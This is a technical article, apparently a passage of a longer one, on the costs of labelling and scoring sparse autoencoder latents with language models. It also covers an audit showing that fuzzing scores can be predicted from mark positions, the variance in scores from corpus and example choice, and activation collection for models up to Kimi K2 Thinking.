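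The token-by-token row probably doesn't describe the procedure that uses a separate prompt for every token. That procedure produces one output token for each token of text, or about 3,200 for 100 contexts of 32 tokens, but the table lists 46,700. The row has 4,969 input and 467 output tokens per context, close to the 4,815 and 320 that EleutherAI measured in 2024 for a simulator that writes out its predictions in JSON. The JSON version works with an ordinary chat model but costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

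The real price gap may be larger. Llama and Claude gave similar fuzzing and detection scores, but simulation is harder, and its median score was 0.29 with Llama and 0.33 with Claude. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of detection or fuzzing on Llama with that of simulation on Claude. By that comparison, even all-at-once simulation costs 54 times as much as detection, which costs $588.

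### Labels against scores

Detection costs $5,880 per million latents, 29 times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues quote for the labels. This ratio is too high, because the example contexts alone would cost $435 at the $0.34 per million tokens that the scoring prices imply. The $200 would fit a price of about $0.15 per million tokens, roughly what EleutherAI's 2024 figures imply for GPT-4o mini, so it may have been calculated for a different model.

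Labelling a million latents would cost about $1,050 at $0.34 per million tokens, using the earlier assumption of 3,000 input and 100 output tokens per label. Detection on 100 contexts per latent costs 5.6 times as much as labelling and makes up 85% of the combined cost of labelling and scoring. Adding fuzzing brings the scoring cost to $12,640, or 92% of the combined cost. Paulo and colleagues used 200 contexts per latent in their own experiments, which would double the scoring cost for a million latents to about $25,000.

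EleutherAI's blog post of July 2024 instead gave lower prices for scoring than for labelling. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels cost $3,400 per million latents and detection or fuzzing cost $2,540. With GPT-4o mini, the prices were $160 and $125. Scoring cost less because these prices cover only five examples per latent, enough for one call. At the same rates, scoring seven examples per latent would cost more than labelling.

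The post's best-known figure, $8,500 for labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Claude, also seems to cover only one scoring call per label. At EleutherAI's prices, one label and one scoring call for each of those latents would cost about $8,900. But EleutherAI's experiments used 70 examples per latent for each scoring method. At that rate, scoring 1.5 million latents would have cost about $53,000 with detection and about another $53,000 with fuzzing.

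The post may also undercount the scoring tokens. It lists 725 that stay the same in every call and 53 that change, which is very few for a label and five excerpts. The later paper lists about 255 for detection and 270 for fuzzing, so the 53 may refer to a single excerpt. With the higher count, scoring five examples would still cost slightly less than generating a label.

### A bill for 540 latents

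These prices are all calculated, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports an actual cost. The team used EleutherAI's method on 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B that each respond mainly to one language. They paid about $50, with $5 for labels and $45 for scores.

GPT-4.1 wrote the labels from 40 top-activating examples with 32 tokens of surrounding text. The scorer then tested each label on 100 contexts by detection and on another 100 by fuzzing. Andrylie and colleagues describe the scorer only as "another LLM", but the price suggests it was GPT-4.1 or something similar. At release, GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, and with the token counts from the table above, scoring 540 latents both ways would cost about $42.

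Scoring therefore accounted for 90% of the cost, close to the 92% calculated for Llama at a single token price. Andrylie and colleagues kept their bill small by labelling only 540 of two million latents. They chose these by measuring how often each latent was active in 15 languages, which requires no calls to an explainer or scorer. At the same cost per latent, labelling and scoring a million latents would cost about $93,000, and all two million would have cost around $185,000.

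Andrylie and colleagues got median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, almost the same as Paulo and colleagues got with the cheaper Llama 3.1 70B. Average precision was 0.85, but recall was only 0.64. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to giving GPT-4.1 only examples with the strongest activations, while the test also included weak ones. Giving it examples from the whole range would have cost no more.

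### Cheaper and dearer labels

Paulo and colleagues varied the labelling procedure on about 500 latents (fewer for some comparisons) to find out what improves a label. The scorer was Llama 3.1 70B, and the numbers are medians.

| Labelling procedure | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
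| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Top-activating examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The 8B explainer's labels were clearly worse than the 70B model's, but Claude's were no better than the 70B model's, at roughly nine times Llama's input price. Paulo and colleagues had not adjusted their prompts for Claude, so it might have done better with different ones. Human labels, which they wrote for only 100 latents, also did no better on fuzzing and detection. The human labels did score higher on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29 for the Llama 70B labels, so fuzzing and detection may not measure everything that makes a human label good.

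Step-by-step reasoning, which brought no gain in the paper, had made labels vaguer in EleutherAI's earlier experiments because the explainer concentrated on irrelevant details.

Using more examples to write each label improved scores up to 40 examples, but not beyond. Cutting the number from 40 to 10 saves 960 tokens per latent, or about $330 per million latents at $0.34 per million tokens, and lowers both scores by 0.03. Testing each label on five or six fewer contexts would save the same amount and hardly affect a score based on 100 contexts. Labels make up so little of the total cost that spending less on them is a poor way to save money.

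### What caching saves

Of fuzzing's 19,600 input tokens, 14,200 are the same for every latent. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as

```
5,400 + 0.1 × 14,200 = 6,820 full-price tokens
```

which is a saving of 65%. At the table's price for Llama, fuzzing would fall from $676 to about $240 per 100,000 latents, and detection from $588 to about $220. Caching reduces the price of all-at-once simulation even more, because 83% of its input is reusable. That method would then cost 3.7 times as much as fuzzing, down from 5.3 times.

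Whether a team gets this discount depends on the provider. The reusable opening of each call is 710 tokens for fuzzing and 595 for detection, which is long enough for Claude Haiku 5.5's cache but too short for that of OpenAI's recent models. Some models bring no saving. For example, OpenRouter's *Meta* listing shows that customers paid the full list price, on average, for Llama 3.1 70B input in late November 2026. OpenRouter passes requests on to the companies that host models, and EleutherAI took its 2024 prices from there.

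### The same table at late-2026 prices

Repeating the paper's scoring with Llama 3.1 70B now costs more than twice as much because the model's price has risen. The table's prices work out to $0.34 per million tokens. OpenRouter listed the model at $0.40 earlier in 2026 and at $0.72 by late November, when Amazon Bedrock was the only provider still offering it there.

Newer models are a better deal. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the same as Haiku 5.5. Anthropic lists the larger Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10. With the token counts unchanged, 100,000 latents would cost:

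| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Sonnet 5 | Luna or Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $1,240 | $3,640 | $182 | $75 |
| Fuzzing | $1,430 | $4,170 | $208 | $81 |
| Simulation, all at once | $7,550 | – | – | – |
| Simulation, token by token | $39,100 | $146,000 | $7,300 | $3,250 |

The all-at-once row has no prices for the closed models because the method needs log-probabilities, which providers of such models did not return when Paulo and colleagues wrote. The figures in the last column hold only if every call reuses the stored opening and reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, as they do on most of Anthropic's models.

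Batch processing halves these prices but makes caching less reliable. Using Haiku in batches to label a million latents and score them by detection and fuzzing would cost about $950 if nearly every call hit the cache, and about $2,000 if only 30% did. At the paper's prices for Llama, the same work would have cost about $13,700.

Embedding scoring has lost much of its price advantage over detection. It cost $50 per 100,000 latents, about a twelfth of the price of detection on Llama, but detection on Haiku with caching costs only $75. Embedding models may have become cheaper too, and a team can run a small one on its own hardware. Even so, there is now less reason to accept embedding scoring's weaker agreement with human ratings.

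Detection on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at its mid-2024 price, cost 30 times as much as it now does on Haiku 5.5 without caching. The price fell about 4.3-fold a year over those 28 months. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price of detection would have fallen almost 400-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

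Part of the difference arises because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering a benchmark question, which can fall when a model needs fewer tokens to reach the answer. A detection call has about 850 input tokens whichever model processes it. Haiku 5.5 may also be more capable than the task requires, in which case a cheaper model would be enough.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year while the capability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Models could already score labels well in 2024, so the slower rate is the better guide for labelling budgets. If that rate holds, detection at Haiku's current standard would cost about $40 per 100,000 latents by late 2027, without caching.

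A team has to keep changing its scorer to benefit from falling prices, and this affects the scores. On the same labels, the median detection score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 with the 70B model. A team that moves to a cheaper scorer therefore has to rescore some of its old labels before it can compare them with new ones.

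## What an audit of stored scores found

Detection and fuzzing are now cheap enough to run on every label, but the scores mean little if a scorer could get them without the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026), Xupeng Chen tested this on fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia by looking for simple rules that answer the test items correctly without using the label or the text.

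The main sample has 1,001 runs on 500 random latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B were the scorers in 500 runs each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. In a typical run, the scorer judged the marked tokens in 20 contexts that activate the latent and five that do not. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight:

```
balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating contexts accepted
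                         + share of non-activating contexts rejected)
```

The language models averaged 0.838, while the rule "yes if the centre token has a mark" scored 0.979.

### How the marks give away the answer

Neuronpedia's contexts for these latents are 17 tokens long, and the program cuts them around the token on which the latent is most active. That is the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating contexts. Because fuzzing marks the strongly active tokens, it nearly always marks the ninth. For the hypothetical latent that responds to delays, the marked token might be "cancelled" in a sentence about a train.

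The program uses a random number generator to place the marks in non-activating contexts, but resets it to the same starting value each time. The marks therefore fall at the same positions in every such context, and these positions almost never include the ninth.

The number of marks differs too. In an activating context, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the context's highest activation. For non-activating contexts, it sets the number of marks by counting all active tokens, however weak. Non-activating contexts therefore had 3.6 marks on average, against 1.9 for activating ones, and a rule based only on the mark count scored 0.969.

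Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes a different setup, with the same proportion of marked tokens in both groups and 100 contexts of each kind instead of 20 activating and five non-activating. With only five non-activating contexts, changing the answer on one of them moves the balanced accuracy by 0.1.

The stored runs include the texts, activations and answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the scoring program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in non-activating contexts. If those positions were random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. The 0.969 for the number of marks is safer because it doesn't depend on this guess.

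Newer runs have similar problems. In 27 runs on 12 latents of Gemma 2 2B, the contexts are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scored only 0.552. A rule based on the number of marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of delphi always marks position 24 of 32 in a non-activating context, but only 4.3% of activating contexts have a mark there. A rule that says yes unless position 24 is marked therefore accepts 95.7% of the activating contexts and rejects all the non-activating ones, scoring 0.978.

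Chen gives a general limit for rules that use only the marks:

```
highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)
```

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of marks differs between the two groups. It is 1 if the marks always reveal the group and 0 if both groups have the same distribution, in which case no rule based only on the marks can beat guessing. Detection avoids the problem because its contexts have no marks.

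Chen also found that delphi uses the same random seed to choose the explainer's examples and the test examples. As a result, the explainer had already received 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent, which may make its labels look better than they are.

### Sequence order in OpenAI's simulation data

OpenAI's 2023 data contain a different cue, the order of the excerpts. For each neuron, the files list the five top-activating excerpts first, followed by random ones. Chen tested a rule on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The rule predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none elsewhere. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

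Chen came up with this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 never received the excerpts in that order, so GPT-4 cannot have used it. The result does show that knowing which excerpts are active is enough for a higher score than GPT-4's, without any idea of which tokens matter. A formula separates the two abilities:

```
r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²)  +  r_b × η × η̂
```

Here r is the simulation score, r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' true and predicted averages. η² is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gave every token its excerpt's true average would score exactly η, which was 0.288 on these neurons.

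Chen also ran Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. With the same labels, Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 more than GPT-4. The second term accounted for 0.027 of that lead, so Jev was mainly better at telling active excerpts from random ones, an ability that detection measures at a fraction of the price.

### What cleaner tests would cost

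Chen removed the position cue by cutting 64-token windows at random offsets, so the peak could fall anywhere. In simulation, predicting activity only on the centre token scored 0.732 on Neuronpedia's crops but 0.003 on these windows. Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels among the latents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones, so both models were using the labels.

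Random offsets don't raise the cost of scoring if the windows stay the same length. Lengthening the windows from 32 to 64 tokens would add 3,200 input tokens per latent for 100 contexts, or about $320 per million latents at Haiku 5.5's price. A team that saved only short, centred crops also has to run the subject model again. That run has to include the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.978 with Neuronpedia's values when the token was included and 0.082 when it wasn't.

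Chen proposes marking each non-activating context at the same positions as a randomly chosen activating context of the same latent. This needs no extra calls to a scorer. Chen derived the method mathematically but has not built or tested a set of contexts marked this way.

Shuffled labels are the only remedy that needs many more model calls. Scoring every latent a second time with a wrong label would double the scoring cost, but a sample is enough to check the test. Fuzzing 1,000 latents on 100 contexts each costs about $2 with Haiku. Chen also recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach without the label, which takes no model calls.

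Jev itself costs less than Haiku with caching. Chen calculates that detection on 100 contexts costs $58 per 100,000 latents with Jev and $75 with Haiku. Simulation with Jev costs between $931 and $2,222, depending on how many activation levels are offered, because each token needs its own question that repeats the list of levels. Simulation with Haiku costs $3,250.

Training a small scorer on stored results would be riskier. Chen trained a model with 22.7 million parameters to predict which tokens activate a latent, using Neuronpedia's crops. It scored 0.526 on new latents, but an identical model trained without labels scored 0.438. The model trained with labels fell to 0.193 on the random-offset windows, so it had evidently learned a good deal about how Neuronpedia crops its contexts.

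### Did the cues change any conclusions?

The language models rarely followed the centre cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen found 16 items of this kind for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating contexts that had no mark in the centre, and rejected all five non-activating contexts that had one. They may have used the number of marks, since they were somewhat more accurate on latents where that number was a better guide to the right answer. But the rank correlation was only about 0.3, and something else about those latents could explain it.

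A cue could also inflate all the scores without changing which latents rank highest. To test this, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 latents on the stored crops and on the random-offset windows. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, perhaps partly because the new windows were longer and contained more inactive text. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The stored scores correlated less strongly with the centre rule's scores (0.512). By the criterion Chen had set in advance, the cue was present but had not been shown to reorder the latents.

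This test could miss a partial reordering. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings, it consistently detected harm only if the cropping determined at least 70% of the mix. The test also covered only one dictionary and one scorer. The stored rankings may be roughly right, but a score of 0.84 on these items is not evidence of a good label.

### Corpus, examples, explainer and wording

Removing the cues would not make scores from different teams comparable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), Sinie van der Ben and colleagues measured how much other choices change scores. They used dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, tested about 250 latents in most experiments, and used Gemini Flash as the scorer in every experiment.

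The audit varied one thing at a time: the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), the sample of contexts (five random draws of ten from each latent's top 100), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini), and the wording of each label (three paraphrases). It also scored three dictionary architectures for comparison. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, it measured purity, which is high if the texts that activate a latent most strongly all fit its label.

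The table gives each source's share of the variance in percent, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw of examples | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

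These shares are approximate, because van der Ben and colleagues did not run every combination, and their main text and full table give slightly different figures. The overall pattern is still clear enough to show that a difference between two papers' scores could easily come from the corpus or the choice of examples, even if one paper has the better dictionary.

Some of the corpus effect may be real, since a latent can behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. That explanation works less well for the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on the Pile and the ten with the highest on C4 overlapped less than two random lists would.

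The effect of the draws needs more caution. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The scores rise and fall together across the two models, which should not happen if the draws were independent. Something the two experiments shared, perhaps a random seed that fixed the order of the test texts, probably caused much of this variation. Purity follows the same pattern, but detection stays between 0.60 and 0.63.

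Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every kind of variation, but this may not apply to delphi's version. In their setup, average fuzzing scores were only about 0.51 to 0.57, barely above guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76. When nearly all latents score close to 0.5, most of the differences between their scores are noise.

Comparing the labels does not reveal these problems. For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time.

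### Three labels for every latent

A team can also look for bad labels by writing several labels for each latent and checking whether they agree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *DECODE* for all 16,384 latents of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each wrote one label per latent. Each label had a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score, making nine scores per latent.

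Kim and colleagues split the labels into phrases, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and measured how much the three explainers agreed. Three interpretability researchers then used an interface showing the labels, scores and activating contexts to sort latents into five categories. Each researcher made about 140 to 170 judgments in roughly two hours, and a classifier extended these to the rest of the dictionary.

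In all three researchers' results, about half of the latents (45% to 51%) were well explained, and most of the others (43% to 46% of all latents) were noisy, meaning that their activating contexts had no coherent pattern. If that is right, better labels would not fix most of the failures, because the fault lies in the dictionary. However, these percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which performed poorly. On 233 latents that one of the authors had sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8, its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all categories equally, was only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers' own judgments.

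Sorting latents by automatic score alone missed most of the noisy ones. This procedure recognised 10% of them and classified 58% as well explained, compared with 67% to 87% recognised in the researchers' results. But the procedure was lenient, since it accepted an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stricter threshold would presumably have caught more.

Agreement between explainers could also mislead. For one latent, the explainers agreed on "careful examination of records", but a researcher checked the contexts and found several that did not fit. The researchers also disagreed with one another, mainly about how strictly to separate well-explained latents from noisy ones.

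Scoring each latent separately misses some failures. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Both labels were accurate, and a researcher found the arbitrary split only by comparing the two.

Three labels, each with three scores, cost about three times as much as one label with its scores. Labelling these 16,384 latents and scoring them by detection and fuzzing would cost about $210 at Haiku's full price, with 100 contexts per test. The three researchers cost $630, at $70 an hour for a three-hour session each.

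### What more scoring can and cannot fix

For the average score of a dictionary, the variance of the error is roughly

```
L / n  +  C / (n × m)  +  P / R
```

where n is the number of latents scored and m the number of contexts per latent. L is the variance between latents, C the variance between contexts, and P the variance of shifts that affect all latents together, such as those from the corpus or the explainer. R is the number of independent versions of the pipeline. Scoring more latents shrinks the first two terms, and more contexts shrink only the second. Neither affects the third.

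The third term can be large. The average simulation scores from the five Pythia draws have a standard deviation of 0.24, while the sampling error of each average, with about 240 latents, is about 0.02. Scoring a million latents with one of these draws would nearly eliminate the sampling error but would not reduce the variation between draws. The five average detection scores span less than 0.02, so one draw is enough to estimate the average for detection.

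Individual latents do need more contexts. Van der Ben and colleagues measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

```
ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)
```

Across draws, detection had an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. If the errors of different draws are independent, averaging k draws gives a reliability of

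```
k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)
```

Each draw used about 20 test contexts, so reaching 0.5 would take five draws (100 contexts) on Pythia and 14 draws (280 contexts) on Apertus. Reaching 0.75 would take 280 contexts on Pythia and 800 on Apertus. At Haiku's full price, detection with that many contexts would cost about $5,100 per million latents on Pythia and $14,600 on Apertus, not counting the new label that each draw requires. A smaller budget can be enough to estimate a dictionary's average score, but not to identify its ten best latents.

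Chen scored 105 labels for 49 latents on both the stored crops and the random-offset windows. The best-scoring label differed between the two sets for roughly 29% of the latents. But it differed about as often between two halves of the same set, so about ten windows per latent were too few to identify the best label.

Adding more contexts doesn't remove a cue that is present in every test item, or expose an overly broad label if the inactive contexts are all easy. For shifts that come from the pipeline, the money is better spent on repeating the whole process on a small sample with different corpora, seeds and explainers. Labelling 1,000 latents five times with Haiku, and scoring them each time by detection and fuzzing on 100 contexts, would cost about $21.

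## Collecting activations for small and trillion-parameter models

A scorer can test a label on 100 contexts only if the team has found enough text that activates the latent. Finding that text takes a few minutes of computing for common latents. For rare ones, the subject model may have to process hundreds of millions of tokens, and collection, which cost about $1 in the earlier Gemma example, becomes a noticeable part of the total cost.

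### How many tokens a rare latent needs

The expected number of activations is the latent's activation density (the fraction of tokens on which it is non-zero) times the number of tokens:

```
expected activations = density × tokens
tokens needed        = examples wanted / density
```

If a latent activates once in ten million tokens, finding the 40 examples the explainer uses to write its label takes 400 million tokens. In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues also tested each label on 100 activating contexts, for a total of 140 contexts per latent.

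| Density | Expected activations in 10 million tokens | Tokens for 40 examples | Tokens for 140 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 400,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 4 million | 14 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 40 million | 140 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 400 million | 1.4 billion |

These are averages, and a given sample may contain fewer examples. If activations occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and 400 million tokens yield fewer than 40 examples of the rarest latent almost half the time. A 95% chance of getting 40 takes about 510 million tokens. The probability of finding no examples at all is

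```
P(none) = e^(−density × tokens)
```

A latent that activates on one in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a latent that never activates in such a sample is not necessarily dead. Its density is probably below three in 10 million, because a more common latent would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing.

Real activations also cluster. The hypothetical latent for delays might activate 20 times on one page about a rail strike and then not again for a million tokens. Forty activations could come from two pages, and the explainer would probably write a label about rail strikes. A team needs examples from many texts, so the token counts in the table are minimums.

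### Coverage in 10 million tokens

The documentation for delphi recommends collecting activations over at least 10 million tokens. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used exactly that amount for Pythia, Llama and Gemma models alike. For an average latent it is plenty. The 131,000-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have about 43 active latents per token, so the average latent activates about 3,300 times:

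```
10,000,000 × 43 / 131,072 ≈ 3,300
```

But activations are spread very unevenly, and many latents get far fewer. The following table adds longer contexts and a smaller dictionary to the earlier coverage figures from Paulo and colleagues. All the figures are for 10 million tokens. RedPajama-v2 is the web text they used for most of their work.

| Dictionary | Text | Context length | Never active | At most about 200 activations |
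|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 latents | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 latents | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 5% | – |
| 131,000 latents | Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 latents | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | – | about 10% |

Two hundred activations is roughly where a shortage begins, since the procedure uses 140 activating contexts and one context can contain several activations.

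Switching from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile, which is closer to the dictionaries' training data, made about 18,000 more latents per layer available for labelling without any extra tokens. Choosing the right text is therefore the most efficient way to improve coverage. Label quality hardly changed, with a median detection score of 0.76 on the Pile and 0.74 on RedPajama-v2. However, van der Ben and colleagues found in their audit that the corpus can change which latents score best.

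Longer contexts also helped. The dictionaries were trained on 1,024-token texts, and some latents may respond to things that rarely occur in the first 256 tokens, such as a passage that repeats an earlier one. Even when examples of such a latent are collected, its label may still be poor, because the explainer receives snippets of only 32 tokens.

Each context also has to start with a beginning-of-text token, as Chen's recomputed activations showed. Paulo and colleagues include the token but discard Gemma's activations on it, because the dictionaries were not trained on that position.

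The comparison with the 16,000-latent dictionary shows that larger dictionaries are harder to cover. Both dictionaries have around 40 active latents per token, so the average latent in the smaller one activates about seven times as often. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary also learned more latents specific to its training data. With 16 million latents and 50 active per token, the average latent would activate about 30 times in 10 million tokens, which is too few even for the explainer's prompt.

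A team that doubles the size of its dictionary needs roughly twice as much text to keep the same number of examples per latent. The encoder also needs twice as much compute for each token, so its total compute grows with the square of the dictionary size. The cost of collecting activations can therefore grow faster than the cost of writing and scoring labels, though it starts much lower.

Some teams leave out rare latents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which studies domain-specific dictionaries, collected activations on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. It considered only latents with at least 250 examples and evaluated at most 1,000 of them. The minimum of 250 ensures there are enough examples for the 40 in the explainer's prompt and the 50 in the test. If each example is one activation, it also excludes latents that activate fewer than about five times per million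 tokens. The average score then describes only the more common latents, and comparing dictionaries of different sizes may be unfair because the larger one loses more of its latents.

### What to save

A program can save the results of this run in several forms. The table compares their sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

| What the program saves | 10 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
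|---|---|---|
| Every latent's value on every token | 2.6 TB | 105 TB |
| Gemma's own activation vectors | 72 GB | 2.9 TB |
| Only the non-zero latent values | 5 GB | 200 GB |
| 40 contexts per latent | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |

These estimates assume two bytes per value. A non-zero entry takes ten bytes because the program must also record which latent and token it belongs to. The last row uses the earlier figure of 10 kilobytes per latent.

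More than 99.9% of the activation values are zero, so delphi saves only the non-zero values, their locations and the tokens of the text. With about 50 active latents per token, 10 million tokens give 500 million non-zero entries. The subject model produces these entries token by token, but the explainer uses them latent by latent, so delphi splits its files by latent number. A worker that labels one range of latents can then load only the files for that range.

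A program can use these files to calculate each latent's density, rebuild any context and sample from the whole range of activation strengths. It can also find harder inactive contexts for scoring. Delphi does this by using a small embedding model and a search index to find inactive contexts close in meaning to the active ones.

However, the files grow with the amount of text. For 400 million tokens and all 42 layers of Gemma, they would take up about 8 TB. A program can avoid this by updating a list of the 40 strongest examples per latent as it runs and discarding everything else. But labels based on only the strongest examples tend to be too narrow, and the discarded activations can't be used to test them.

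A fixed-size random sample for each latent would take no more space and would still include weak activations. The program can build it in one pass by accepting each new activation with a probability that falls as more arrive. *Resurrecting the Salmon* also capped storage at 5,000 examples per latent.

Teams mostly save the subject model's activation vectors for training dictionaries. A token of text takes two bytes to store, while its activation vector can take several kilobytes (*How Small Can We Go?*, 2026). *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) puts the storage for training a large dictionary at several terabytes.

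*CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training a related kind of dictionary that spans several layers, can either save activation vectors or compute them during training. Saving them is worthwhile when training uses the same vectors several times. Labelling a finished dictionary needs only one pass, so the program can run the encoder straight after the subject model and then discard each vector.

### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

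For a much larger subject model, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) gives measured figures. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran 3 billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It saved the activation vectors from one layer in order to train a sparse autoencoder. A node, which is a server with eight GPUs, processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes finished in about six hours:

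```
3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds ≈ 6 hours
```

The compressed vectors took up about 33 TB, or 11 kilobytes per token.

At the same speed, one node would process the usual 10 million tokens for labelling in 12 minutes, or 1.6 GPU-hours. The earlier estimate for Gemma 2 9B was about half a GPU-hour, including the encoders for all 42 layers. Kimi has more than 100 times as many parameters as Gemma, but the gap is small partly because Kimi uses only about 32 billion of them for each token.

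The speed also depends on running the model on existing text, which is much faster than generating new text because the GPUs process a prompt's tokens in parallel. Even to study how Kimi reasons, a team can generate the answers first, then feed them back in as prompts and record the activations for every token. Generating new answers still costs money, but the team can do that on an ordinary server without recording activations.

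Goodfire built its recording system into SGLang, an open-source program for running large models. SGLang keeps the GPUs busy by packing tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and splitting long texts into pieces. Goodfire therefore had to record where each activation vector came from and put the texts back together afterwards.

Moving the vectors off the GPUs was the other difficulty, because waiting for each transfer would slow the model down badly. Goodfire's system first makes a quick copy within GPU memory so the model can keep running. Separate processes then move the copy to the server's main memory, compress it and write it to disk. The system collects the vectors after the eight GPUs have combined their partial results, so it doesn't have to assemble them from eight pieces.

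### The price of reading more text

Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, so the prices below assume nodes with eight Nvidia H200s. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median on-demand price of $4.61 per H200 per hour for November 2026, or about $37 an hour per node. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which is due for revision in October, lists a reserved node at $47.76 an hour in most regions.

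| Tokens read by Kimi | Node-hours | At the median price | At the AWS price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (the usual labelling sample) | 0.2 | $7 | $9 |
| 400 million (40 examples at 1 in 10 million) | 7.9 | $290 | $380 |
| 1.4 billion (140 examples at 1 in 10 million) | 27.8 | $1,020 | $1,330 |
| 3 billion (Goodfire's run) | 59.5 | $2,200 | $2,840 |

Sarı found providers listing H200s at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, which would put the cost of Goodfire's run between about $1,000 and $6,600. The table also leaves out the time for loading the model, which could take as long as the 12-minute run.

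Goodfire says a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. Ten nodes for a full week would cost about $62,000 at the median price, so the engineering saved far more on this one run than it would cost to label a million latents with a cheap model.

Even with a trillion-parameter model, collecting activations for the usual sample costs $7, which is 2% of the $350 it would cost to write a million labels with Haiku 5.5. If the sample had to include 140 examples of each latent that activates once in ten million tokens, collection would cost about $1,000, nearly three times as much as writing the labels.

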